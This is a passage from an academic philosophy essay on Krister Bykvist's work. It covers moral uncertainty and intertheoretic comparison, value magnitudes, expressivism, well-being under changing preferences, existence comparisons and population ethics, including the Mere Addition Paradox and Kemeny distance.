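The exchange rate can't be both 9 and 18, so the method contradicts itself. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

Tarsney suggested a variant on which theories share categories of reasons. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should assume, other things being equal, that beauty has the same weight in both. A person who thinks otherwise needs a further belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare. They are right that Tarsney has not explained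 what makes a comparison true. But his principle still looks like sensible advice for someone who accepts that comparisons can be true and wants to know which to believe.

Another approach compares theories only by the shape of their rankings, regardless of what they value. One version treats variance voting as the truth about how theories compare, not as a fallback. Suppose one utilitarian counts only humans, and another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 other animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. If we rescale the two theories so that their best and worst options line up, the second utilitarian's 500 becomes 100, and the 100 humans are worth only 20. Anyone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues need only the modest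 claim, which is hard to dispute, that she makes no mistake if she refuses to draw that conclusion.

### Amplified theories and the weight of things

Their own account starts from a possibility that the sceptic rules out, which is that one theory can be an amplified version of another. The two theories have the same structure, but every difference is larger on the amplified one. For example, both might make the gap between B and C four times the gap between A and B, while each gap is twice as big on one theory as on the other.

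Sophie at first believes that her relationships add value to the welfare of her family and friends. She then decides that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might conclude that relationships add nothing, so her friends matter only as much as strangers always did. Or she might conclude that she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, so strangers matter as much as her friends always did. The resulting theories rank all options identically, but they differ on *why* it is good to save a life, and disappointment would be fitting only in the first case. MacAskill and colleagues add that a 20% credence in the second theory should affect her choices more than a 20% credence in the first. A sceptic will not grant that, since it presupposes that the stakes differ. The contrast in fitting reactions is better evidence, but it depends on the view Sophie used to hold, and Kantianism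 and utilitarianism are not both revisions of a single earlier view.

To explain how amplified theories are possible, the three turn to a debate about whether there could be a world just like ours except that everything in it is twice as massive. Comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. All those relations would be the same in the doubled world, so comparativists count it as the same world as ours. Absolutists hold that each object has its mass independently of other objects and that the relations follow from these masses, so they count the two worlds as different.

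Brent Mundy worked out an absolutist theory in 1987. On his account, "greater than" holds between masses, not between massive objects, and a mass is a property that exists whether or not anything has it. A technical advantage of this theory is that it can explain how we measure mass with numbers even in a finite universe. The traditional proof that we can do so assumes that for any two objects there is a third as massive as both together, which is false in a finite universe, although objects there would still have masses.

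The universal scale account treats choiceworthiness in the same way. Each option has some quantity of choiceworthiness in itself, and the same quantities are available whichever moral theory is true. The gap between A and B on one theory equals the gap between C and D on another if the quantities that A and B would have, were the first theory true, are as far apart as the quantities that C and D would have, were the second true. An amplified theory puts the options further apart on the common scale.

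Ross had a simpler proposal. For him, to say that the stakes are at least nine times as high on one theory as on its rival just means that it would be appropriate to follow the first theory with only 10% credence in it and 90% in the rival. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. They argue that someone with 20% credence in Singer's view of poverty ought to give because so much is at stake if he is right; we do not first see that she ought to give and then infer the stakes. This seems correct about how people reason, but it is a weaker argument about what the comparison consists in, and John Broome and Stefan Riedener have sided with Ross.

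### What makes a comparison true and how anyone could know it

A universal scale explains what would make a comparison true, but not where a given theory falls on the scale. MacAskill and colleagues call their answer to this second problem deflationary. "Utilitarianism" names infinitely many theories, one for each degree of amplification, and a person has to divide her credence among them using the ordinary methods of ethics. If simplicity led Sophie to impartiality, she should favour the version on which relationships add nothing. If she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she has these friends and not others, she should favour the version that treats everyone as kin. A version on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think deserves hardly any credence.

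This works for Sophie, but less well for theories with no shared history. Imagine someone who finds two theories equally likely and is 99% confident that their units are equal, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the second theory's unit is a thousand times larger. Holding the first theory's unit fixed, the second has an average weight of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so it dominates. Holding the second theory's unit fixed, the first has an average weight of about 0.99, so the two are nearly equal. A scale independent of both theories removes the conflict in principle, but to use it she needs credences about where each theory lies on that scale, and intuition provides little basis for these beyond ruling out the absurd cases.

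Tarsney raised two objections that the book answers in footnotes. He pointed out that even if options have intrinsic quantities of choiceworthiness, some theories a person takes seriously may not be about those quantities. MacAskill and colleagues consider replying that such theories are about a different subject, but they find this implausibly strong. They accept instead that their account holds only given a particular view of what morality is. Someone who is unsure of that view may have to treat some of her theories as incomparable, so doubts about metaphysics can lead her from averaging back to variance voting.

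His other objection concerns two people with the same credences, except that every theory the first believes in is an amplified version of the second's. If that is possible, each of us has infinitely many such sets of credences to choose from and will almost certainly pick a wrong one. The three accept that it is possible and reply that the quantities actually present in the world determine which set a person has. A more troubling problem may be that the two people would never choose differently, because doubling every number leaves the ranking by expected choiceworthiness unchanged. Comparativists make the same complaint about the doubled world.

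### Bykvist on value magnitudes

The chapter on comparisons also draws on MacAskill's thesis, but Bykvist took the chapter's central idea much further on his own in *Taking values seriously* (2021), applying it to every kind of value, including moral and aesthetic value. He argues that values are magnitudes, like lengths and masses. They are ordered, and they exist even if nothing has them. For x to be better than y is for x's value to be greater than y's.

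The definition helps explain comparisons that are hard to make sense of without it, even though it looks trivial. For example, Bykvist's parents thought he was better than he is, but they did not think he was better than himself. If we can talk about values, this means that the value they thought he had is greater than the value he has. Similarly, "I could have been better" compares his actual value with one he might have had. A comparison between theories likewise sets the value that x has on one theory against the value that y has on another.

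He also uses a basic operation, ⊕, that combines two values into a third. A value n is neutral if n ⊕ v = v for every value v, much as adding zero leaves a number unchanged. A thing is good if its value is greater than n and bad if its value is less than n. If a good thing has value v, another thing is twice as good if its value is v ⊕ v. Earlier approaches combined the valuable things themselves, which is often impossible. For example, there is no person made up of you and me, so it is unclear how combining people could show that you are twice as virtuous as I am.

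The same approach helps with a puzzle from G. E. Moore, who held that the value of a whole can differ from what one would expect from its parts. Suppose that looking at a painting is as good as listening to a piece of music. Because variety is good, it may still be better to add the music to a second, similar painting than to add the first painting. If value is additive and we combine the experiences, this is a contradiction, since swapping equals should make no difference. Bykvist instead combines values, including any value that the pair has as a pair. The varied pair has more of that value, so its total is greater without contradiction. This solution depends on distinguishing the value something has in its own right from the value it gets from its parts, a distinction he admits is hard to define precisely.

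All this requires a great many abstract entities and an operation he does not define. He argues that the entities' usefulness justifies positing them, as it does for sets in mathematics, but he does not claim to have shown that they explain these comparisons better than every alternative. He also leaves open whether all values of the same kind are comparable with each other. In a 2024 talk at Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, Graham Oddie asked how far magnitudes help with incomparability. The question is pressing for anyone who wants to use magnitudes to compare theories, because if some values on a common scale could not be ranked, some comparisons between theories would remain impossible.

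### Can a desire be 70% certain?

People who think that moral judgements are beliefs about how things are find it natural to talk about quantities of value. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are desire-like attitudes. Expressivists, the main modern non-cognitivists, explain the meaning of moral words by the attitudes those words express. In *Expressivism and moral certitude* (2009), Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued that people who hold such views struggle to make sense of moral uncertainty at all. The book's seventh chapter is based on that paper and a sequel.

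The problem, which Michael Smith had posed in 2002, is that moral judgements vary in at least three ways: how certain they are, how much importance they ascribe to something, and how stable they are under new information. These features can vary independently. You might doubt that autonomy has great value but be sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. Someone who adopts the opinions of whichever newspaper she read last may be very certain and not at all stable. A belief can have all three features, because its degree represents certainty, its content includes the importance it ascribes, and its stability depends on how it responds to evidence. A desire has only strength and stability. Its strength can represent either certainty or importance, which leaves nothing to represent the other.

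James Lenman and Michael Ridge tried to solve this problem by adding a belief. For Lenman, to judge that lying is wrong is to want to follow the wishes of an improved version of oneself and to believe that this improved self would disapprove of lying. The improved self is described in non-moral terms, such as clever and fully informed. The strength of the belief determines the judgment's certainty, and the strength of the imagined disapproval determines its importance. Bykvist and Olson reply that one could be certain what a clever, informed self would want and still wonder whether it is *right*, so Lenman's account captures doubts about psychology but not fundamental moral doubt.

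Ridge noticed this gap and made certainty depend partly on how strongly a person wants to do what her ideal adviser would approve, relative to her other desires. This strangely implies that falling in love would make you less certain that lying is wrong, because your other desires would grow and your moral desire would become relatively weaker. A stronger craving for ice cream would have the same effect. Ridge could use absolute strength instead, but then depression, which weakens desires in general, would weaken moral certainty too. A depressed person may care less about doing right without being any less sure what is right. Ridge later called these objections "powerful" and gave up the account.

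Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, found the missing dimension in Mark Schroeder's attitude of "being for", which takes other attitudes as its objects. On this view, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. The strength of being for represents how certain someone is, and the strength of the blame represents how wrong they think the act is. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it weakly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming it strongly. Schroeder had introduced the attitude to solve another old problem for expressivists, which is to explain what "wrong" means inside complex sentences such as "murder is not wrong". Sepielli argued that any expressivism with a chance of solving that problem can also meet Smith's challenge.

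Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, reply that depression is a problem for this account too. They also give the example of a demon that threatens to torture your family unless you are for praising some practice. You may well come to be for praising it without becoming any more confident that it is right.

Their most interesting argument starts from the fact that certainty has a maximum. We are maximally certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong, so on Sepielli's account we must be fully for *blaming or not blaming* it. It follows that someone who is strongly but not fully for blaming an act is more for blaming-or-not-blaming than for blaming. Suppose someone is for being happy but slightly more for being free. She is then not fully for being happy, so she would have to be more for being-happy-or-not than for being happy, which is absurd.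 Belief and desire differ here, because "X or not X" is always at least as credible as X but never more desirable than the better of X and not X. Sepielli could insist that being for is unlike ordinary preference in this respect, but he would then have to explain how it can still move people to act, which was the reason for treating moral judgement as desire-like.

In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017), Bykvist and Olson rejected two further expressivist proposals by John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder. Ridge adopted a quasi-realist approach, on which expressivists try to earn the right to say everything that realists say. On a common view, how certain people are depends on which bets they would take. That is a fact about a person's attitudes as a whole, so Ridge need not find an extra dimension inside each moral judgement. This avoids some of the earlier trouble,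 since a listless person who bets less on everything can still accept the same odds. But it is much less clear what would count as winning a bet on utilitarianism. James Dreier had remarked that this is as much a problem for realists as for quasi-realists, and Ridge thinks both can do better than Dreier suggested. In *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (2020), Bykvist and Olson argue that Ridge's account faces severe difficulties that do not arise if moral judgements are beliefs.

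Expressivists have to account for moral uncertainty. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor analyses "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty, and so has to explain in expressivist terms what that uncertainty is.

The universal scale depends on how this dispute turns out. The main reason for rejecting absolutism about mass is a reluctance to believe in abstract properties. MacAskill and colleagues say this worry is much weaker for morality. They claim that moral uncertainty is inconsistent with non-cognitivism, and that a book about what to do when morally uncertain has to assume that there are moral truths. That leaves some form of realism, and it would be odd to accept moral facts but not moral properties. But at the end of the chapter they rely on, they admit they have not shown that a plausible non-cognitivist account is impossible, so "inconsistent"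 is too strong. Bykvist is more accommodating in a note to his 2021 paper, where he allows quasi-realists to use value magnitudes too, if they can earn the right to talk about them.

### Goods that nobody is there to favour

Some philosophers who accept that there are truths about value try to explain value in terms of attitudes. On the fitting-attitude analysis, to be good is to be fitting to favour. In *Brentano's Fallacy* (2021), Bykvist traces one version to Franz Brentano, for whom "good" meant "worthy of love". The analysis is meant to replace a puzzling property with attitudes, which we know from experience, and a norm that governs them.

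The fitting-attitude analysis of value is hard to reconcile with value magnitudes. If "better" means "fittingly preferred", and to prefer something is just to be disposed to choose it, then being better is not a matter of having more of anything. If "better" means "worthy of more love", then value can have no more structure than love has. Brentano himself worried that God is infinitely good although nobody can love infinitely.

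Bykvist had already attacked the analysis on other grounds in "No Good Fit" (2009). His example is a state of affairs in which there are happy egrets but no agents, past, present or future. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. This state of affairs seems good, and a definition of "good" should not rule that out.
2. If the analysis is correct, it must be fitting to favour it.
3. Nobody can favour it by bringing it about, since the presence of an agent would prevent it. Nobody can be glad that it is so without believing that it is so, and the existence of any such believer would make the belief false.
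4. So some things may be good although it is not fitting to favour them, and the analysis fails.

Francesco Orsi answered in "Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods" (2013) that there are other ways to favour something. A person can contemplate the egrets' world and approve of it without believing it is real. She only needs to exist in her own world to do this. Bykvist replied to Orsi in 2015 and returned to the analysis in *‘They Smiled at the Good and Frowned at the Bad’* (2023).

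Orsi's answer seems to block the third step, because that step covers only action and gladness. The analysis then depends on what approving contemplation is. If it includes the judgement that the egrets' world is good, the definition is circular. If it is only pleasure at a thought, it is not obvious why the pleasure should fit the egrets' world and not just the thought of it. But it may be hard for Bykvist to insist that no attitude will work, because in the 2021 paper he suggests that even if value is basic and indefinable, it could be a necessary truth that one ought to prefer whatever is better. If a world of happy egrets is better than an empty one, that principle implies that we ought to prefer it, and a defender of the fitting-attitude analysis would need little more.

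## Well-being, changing preferences and future people

Many philosophers give attitudes a large role in well-being, which is how good a life is for the person living it. Preferentialism is the view that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you prefer. But preferences change, and Bykvist has worked on the problems this causes since *Changing Preferences* (1998), a study from his years at Uppsala.

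He borrows a case from Thomas Nagel. A woman had an adventurous youth, and at the time she preferred it to the quiet old age she expected. Now that she is old, she prefers the quiet life. We could say that youth is better for her by her early preferences and old age by her later ones, but then we can't say whether her life has got better or worse. Asking what she would prefer if she knew all the facts doesn't help, because informed preferences can change too.

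In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), Bykvist puts her attitudes in a grid, where a higher number means she favours a period more strongly.

| | Towards her youth | Towards her old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitude in old age | 1 | 2 |

His answer, which he calls diagonalism, is that how good a period is for you is determined by your attitude towards it while you are living it. So we compare the 4 with the 2. Both periods are good for her, and youth is better. What she thought about old age when she was young doesn't affect how good old age is for her.

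One reason to accept this is that what is good for you at a time should matter to you at that time. Diagonalism can also compare childhood with old age, even for someone who could not imagine old age as a child and can no longer remember childhood. On a rival principle, one period is better than another if you prefer it during both. But suppose a woman rates her early life −2 and her later life −4 when she is young, and rates them 4 and 2 when she is old. She always prefers her early life, yet she disliked it at the time and likes her life now. Bykvist thinks her later life is better for her, which seems right. He also shows that the rival principle can rank three periods in a circle, with each better than the next.

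Diagonalism requires that the strength of an attitude at 20 be comparable with the strength of one at 80, which Bykvist assumes for simplicity. If young people just feel everything more strongly, youth will count as the best time of life for nearly everybody, and it isn't obvious that it should. The problem of finding a common unit thus also arises within a single life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, uses Bykvist's grid to argue that diagonalism is false and to explain away its appeal.

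Attitudes towards other times still matter to well-being. A writer might finish her great work and fall into a coma just before it is published. The coma is not a good time for her, but she wanted the work published, and it would be odd if publication did not benefit her at all. Bykvist's solution is to treat the combination of wanting something and getting it as the good thing. When the wanting and the getting happen at different times, the combination makes her life as a whole better without making any particular period better. He does not settle how much weight the combination should have.

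Preferences can also depend on which life you choose. Suppose you would prefer to be single if you married, and married if you stayed single. In 2010, Bykvist argued that we get a contradiction if your desires determine what is good for you and you must prefer whatever is better for you. He concluded that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it when you are leading it. Suppose you would rate married life 5 if you were married, and single life 2 if you were single. Marriage is then better for you, even if you would rate single life 6 while married.

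Health economists face a practical version of the problem when they use preferences to value health states, since patients, former patients and the general public may disagree. PhilPeople lists a paper by Bykvist on this question, and others on L. A. Paul's argument that you cannot rationally choose an experience if you can't know what it is like before you have it. The 2017 paper replies that such experiences pose no general problem for rational choice, although Paul's problem does arise for one type of agent. According to Bykvist's institute profile, he now leads a project on transformative ethics and another on coordination and climate change.

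### Can existing be better for you than never existing?

If well-being depends only on how you feel about a life while leading it, a life that never happens cannot be assigned a level of well-being. Bykvist (2007) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* without relying on preferentialism.

He distinguishes two kinds of benefit. An absolute benefit is something good for you, and a comparative benefit is something better for you than an alternative. A treatment that eases a dying patient's pain without ending it is only a comparative benefit. Harms divide in the same way. If I have to cause you severe pain and I cause as little as I can, I still harm you, though you would have been no better off had I acted differently. So we can benefit people by creating them, in the sense that we create lives that are good for them. Bykvist denies that this makes them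 better off than they would otherwise have been. His argument, applied to a happy woman called Mia, goes like this:

1. Suppose that existing is better for Mia than never existing.
2. Then never existing is worse for her than existing, because "worse" is just the converse of "better".
3. If one state is worse for someone than another, it would still be worse for her if it obtained.
4. So if Mia had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
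5. But nothing can be worse for someone who does not exist, so the supposition is false.

Nils Holtug argued that non-existence has a value of zero, because nothing good or bad happens to someone who never exists. John Broome objected that having no value is different from having a value of zero, just as logic has no temperature but is not therefore colder than the ocean. Bykvist agrees and adds that if Mia never existed, there would be nobody for whom things could be neutral.

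Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject step 3. They think "better for" relates a person to two states of affairs, which exist as abstract things even when they do not obtain. Since Mia exists, her life can be better for her than never existing. Had she never existed, that relation would not have held. Rabinowicz also imagines a guardian angel who cares only about one person and, if her life is wretched, wishes for her sake that she had never existed. Bykvist replies that the angel wants to prevent bad things from happening to her. Non-existence can be good because of what it prevents, as a vaccine is, without being a benefit that anyone enjoys.

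The dispute matters, though it can look verbal because both sides agree that Mia would not have been worse off. Many people think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On that view, adding Mia can make the world better by being better for her if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, but not if Bykvist is. Who is right depends on step 3, which Bykvist supports by saying that a comparative benefit has to be a gain. That is plausible for benefits but less obviously true of everything we call "better for" someone.

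Ingmar Persson goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz and holds that non-existence is worse for the merely possible people who miss out on good lives. Bykvist and Campbell argue against him in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020). In *Comparing existence and non-existence* (2021), Greaves and Cusbert question an assumption that Bykvist shares with Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, that a person is one of the things these comparisons relate. They suggest that the comparisons instead relate possible lives, the ways things might go for a given person. Mia's absence would then be no reason to think the comparison impossible, though on their account this doesn't settle whether existing can be better.

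### Acts that are wrong only if you do them

Bykvist gives another argument against comparisons that hold only if the person exists. Suppose an act is wrong if it is worse for someone than an alternative and better for nobody, and not wrong if it is worse for nobody. You can create an unhappy man or create no one. If you create him, he exists and his existence is worse for him, so creating him is wrong. If you don't, there is nobody for whom creating him would be worse, so creating him is not wrong.

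This breaks normative invariance, the principle that an act's rightness must not depend on whether it is performed. Any view that counts only the interests of actual people will break it in the same way. The result is worse when you must create one of two possible people, both of whom would be unhappy. Whichever one you create, you act wrongly and it would have been right to create the other, so you can't comply with such a theory.

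Bykvist thinks a theory like this is hard to use to decide what to do. You would have to know whether you were going to perform the act before you could work out whether it was wrong, and by then you would have nothing left to decide. But in *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), he argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for an act's wrongness to depend on whether it is performed. So the objection has to be that the theory fails to guide people, and the case with two possible people supports this better than the case with one. Defenders can also change the principles, for example by counting the good and bad things in each outcome, regardless of who exists. Bykvist replies that they then no longer need the disputed comparisons.

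### The neutral level

An extra life might make the world better even if it is not better *for* the person who gets it. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome asks how good a life has to be for this to happen. He uses a critical level, v, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If wᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i, the value of a population is

V = Σ (wᵢ − v)

A life with a well-being of zero is neutral for the person living it. Classical utilitarians set v at zero, but Broome sets it higher. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, Bykvist (2007) argues that Broome therefore faces a choice between two unwelcome conclusions. We can show both by setting v at 5 and considering some example populations.

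| Population | Value when v = 5 |
|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 950 |
| 1,000 people at 6 | 1,000 |
| 10 people at −50 | −550 |
| 1,000 people at 4 | −1,000 |

A thousand people at 6 are better than ten at 100. This is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a much smaller one with very good lives. Ten miserable people are also better than a thousand whose lives are worth living, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Raising v makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept and the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

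A wide neutral range would soften both. The review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the idea intuitively attractive: some lives are bad enough that creating them would be bad, some may be good enough that not creating them would be bad, and for many in between we can say neither. But if adding any life in the range left the world exactly as good, we would get the contradiction in Cecchinato's three worlds. Broome instead treats the neutral level as vague, and accepts that a wide borderline has "incredible" implications of its own.

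Bykvist advises Broome to set v at zero and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome had two reasons for setting v above zero. One was that a life at zero might be as bad as a life spent in a coma. Bykvist answers that if such a life is bad for the person, it is not at zero. If it is bad in some other way, Broome needs a value that doesn't depend on how well-being is distributed, and his theory doesn't allow for one. A life of worthwhile struggle in which every pleasure exactly offsets a pain has zero well-being at every moment, just as a life in a coma does.

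Broome's other reason was that long lives seem better than short ones. One person who lives for four periods at 1 contributes 4 − v, while two people who each live for two periods at 1 together contribute 4 − 2v, so the single long life is better if v is positive. This is meant to fit our reaction that a couple should save their child rather than have another. Bykvist thinks we react this way because the existing child would lose by dying, a child never conceived would lose nothing, and parents have duties to the children they already have. Besides, if the new child would have a blissful life, only an extremely high v would favour saving the existing one, and a v that high would make the Sadistic Conclusion monstrous.

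These replies answer Broome well, but Bykvist's advice is for someone with Broome's broadly utilitarian commitments. He has been less decided when writing for people who don't share them.

### Measuring how far a theory misses

Much of his later work on population ethics belongs to Climate Ethics and Future Generations, a programme that the Institute for Futures Studies hosted from 2018 to 2024. Climate policy affects how many people will live and who they will be, so judging it by its effects on future people requires knowing how to compare populations of different sizes. Arrhenius led the programme, with Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström as co-leaders. Mosquera and Torpman (2024) report in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* that it had a core team of 33 researchers and that its books include *Moral Uncertainty*. Bykvist also edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*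 (2022) with Arrhenius, Tim Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns.

His paper in the programme's last volume, "Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics", starts from the Mere Addition Paradox. Here is a version with illustrative numbers:

| Population | Who lives | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 people at 100, and 99,000 more at 1 | 199,000 |
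| Z | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 |

Three plausible conditions conflict:

1. Mere Addition: adding lives worth living, with no other change, makes a population better. So A+ is better than A.
2. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism: between populations of the same size, one with more well-being in total, shared equally, is better. So Z is better than A+.
3. Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion: A is better than Z.

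The first two imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the third. Someone might reject the step from A+ to Z because it makes the best-off people so much worse off. Bykvist notes that a longer version of the argument reaches Z through many small steps, each needing only a weaker principle. He uses the short version for simplicity.

We can't satisfy all three conditions, and Bykvist says many of us don't know which to drop. He therefore considers Geoff Brennan's idea that a theory can fall short of a condition by more or less. Brennan would trade off the values behind the conditions, much as a shopper who can't afford all the fruit she wants buys fewer apples and fewer bananas. Bykvist objects that the conditions were supposed to determine which trade-offs are acceptable.

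He prefers a measure of distance between rankings that John Kemeny introduced in 1959. We write a ranking as a list of ordered pairs, with (x, y) on the list if x is at least as good as y. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that are on only one of the two lists. For any x and y, the list contains only (x, y) if x is better, only (y, x) if y is better, and both pairs if they are equally good. So where a condition demands a strict preference, a tie adds 1 to the distance and a reversed preference adds 2.

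There are 13 ways to rank A, A+ and Z if we allow ties.

| Ranking | Mere Addition | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Avoidance of Repugnant Conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z > A+ > A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A > Z > A+ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A+ > A > Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The three other strict rankings | | | | 4 each |
| The seven rankings with a tie | | | | 3 each |

The three best rankings each reverse one condition and satisfy the other two. Every ranking with a tie does worse, so the measure excludes both the view that adding people makes no difference to value and the view that A and Z are equally good. But it doesn't settle which of the three is best. Applying it again returns the same three, and a majority vote among them produces a cycle, in which A+ beats A, A beats Z, and Z beats A+.

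Two of the three rankings are familiar from Broome's theory, which, with the numbers above, gives A > Z > A+ if v is 5 and Z > A+ > A if v is zero. Bykvist's advice to Broome therefore amounts to moving from the first ranking to the second, a move the measure does not support.

The exclusion of ties also depends on a simplification. People usually state Mere Addition as the claim that the larger population is *at least as good*, and Bykvist strengthens this to "better". For the usual version, he suggests measuring the distance to the nearest ranking that satisfies the condition. He doesn't rework the example this way, but doing so changes the result. A > Z > A+ now scores 1 and wins outright, while the other two former leaders and five of the rankings with ties score 2. A > Z > A+ wins only because violating the weaker condition adds less to a ranking's score, which is a poor reason to believe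 that extra happy lives make the world worse. Bykvist also assumes that any two populations can be compared, so the 13 candidates don't include a neutral range on which some populations are incomparable.

Bykvist treats the three conditions as equally important, though he says this is unrealistic. He would like to give more weight to violations that are severe or that could arise in realistic cases, but he is unsure how to weigh severity against realism and wonders whether this might lead to another impossibility theorem. He also asks why choosing the right measure should be any easier than deciding which condition to drop. He answers that the work may help with that decision, because looking closely at a violation can show that it is not so bad.

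### Hedging between the theories

The alternative is to spread one's credence over the theories and choose by expected choiceworthiness. Bykvist explored this in his chapter for the *Handbook*, and the 2024 paper illustrates it with these values:

| Population | Theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion | Theory that rejects Mere Addition | Theory that rejects Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
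| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A+ | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 0 |

He leaves the credences as letters, so the numbers below are not his. If the three theories are equally likely, every population averages 1, and hedging produces a three-way tie, as the distance measure does. But a small change in the credences, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 from left to right, breaks the tie under hedging: A averages 1, A+ 1.1 and Z 1.2. Someone who thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is probably false should then still choose Z, the vast population. The Borda rule, which uses only the rankings, gives the same order, with scores of −0.2 for A, 0 for A+ and 0.2 for Z.

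The two rules give different answers when more is at stake on one theory. Suppose the theory that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion gives Z a value of 30 instead of 3, and our credence is only 0.04 in that theory and 0.48 in each of the other two. Z still averages 1.2, ahead of A at 1 and A+ at 0.56, but the Borda rule now ranks A first and Z last. So a person who is 96% confident that Z is worse than A should choose Z if the theories share a unit, and A if she has only their rankings. Bykvist thinks comparisons between theories make sense in some cases, but he says he tries the distance measure because such comparisons are controversial.
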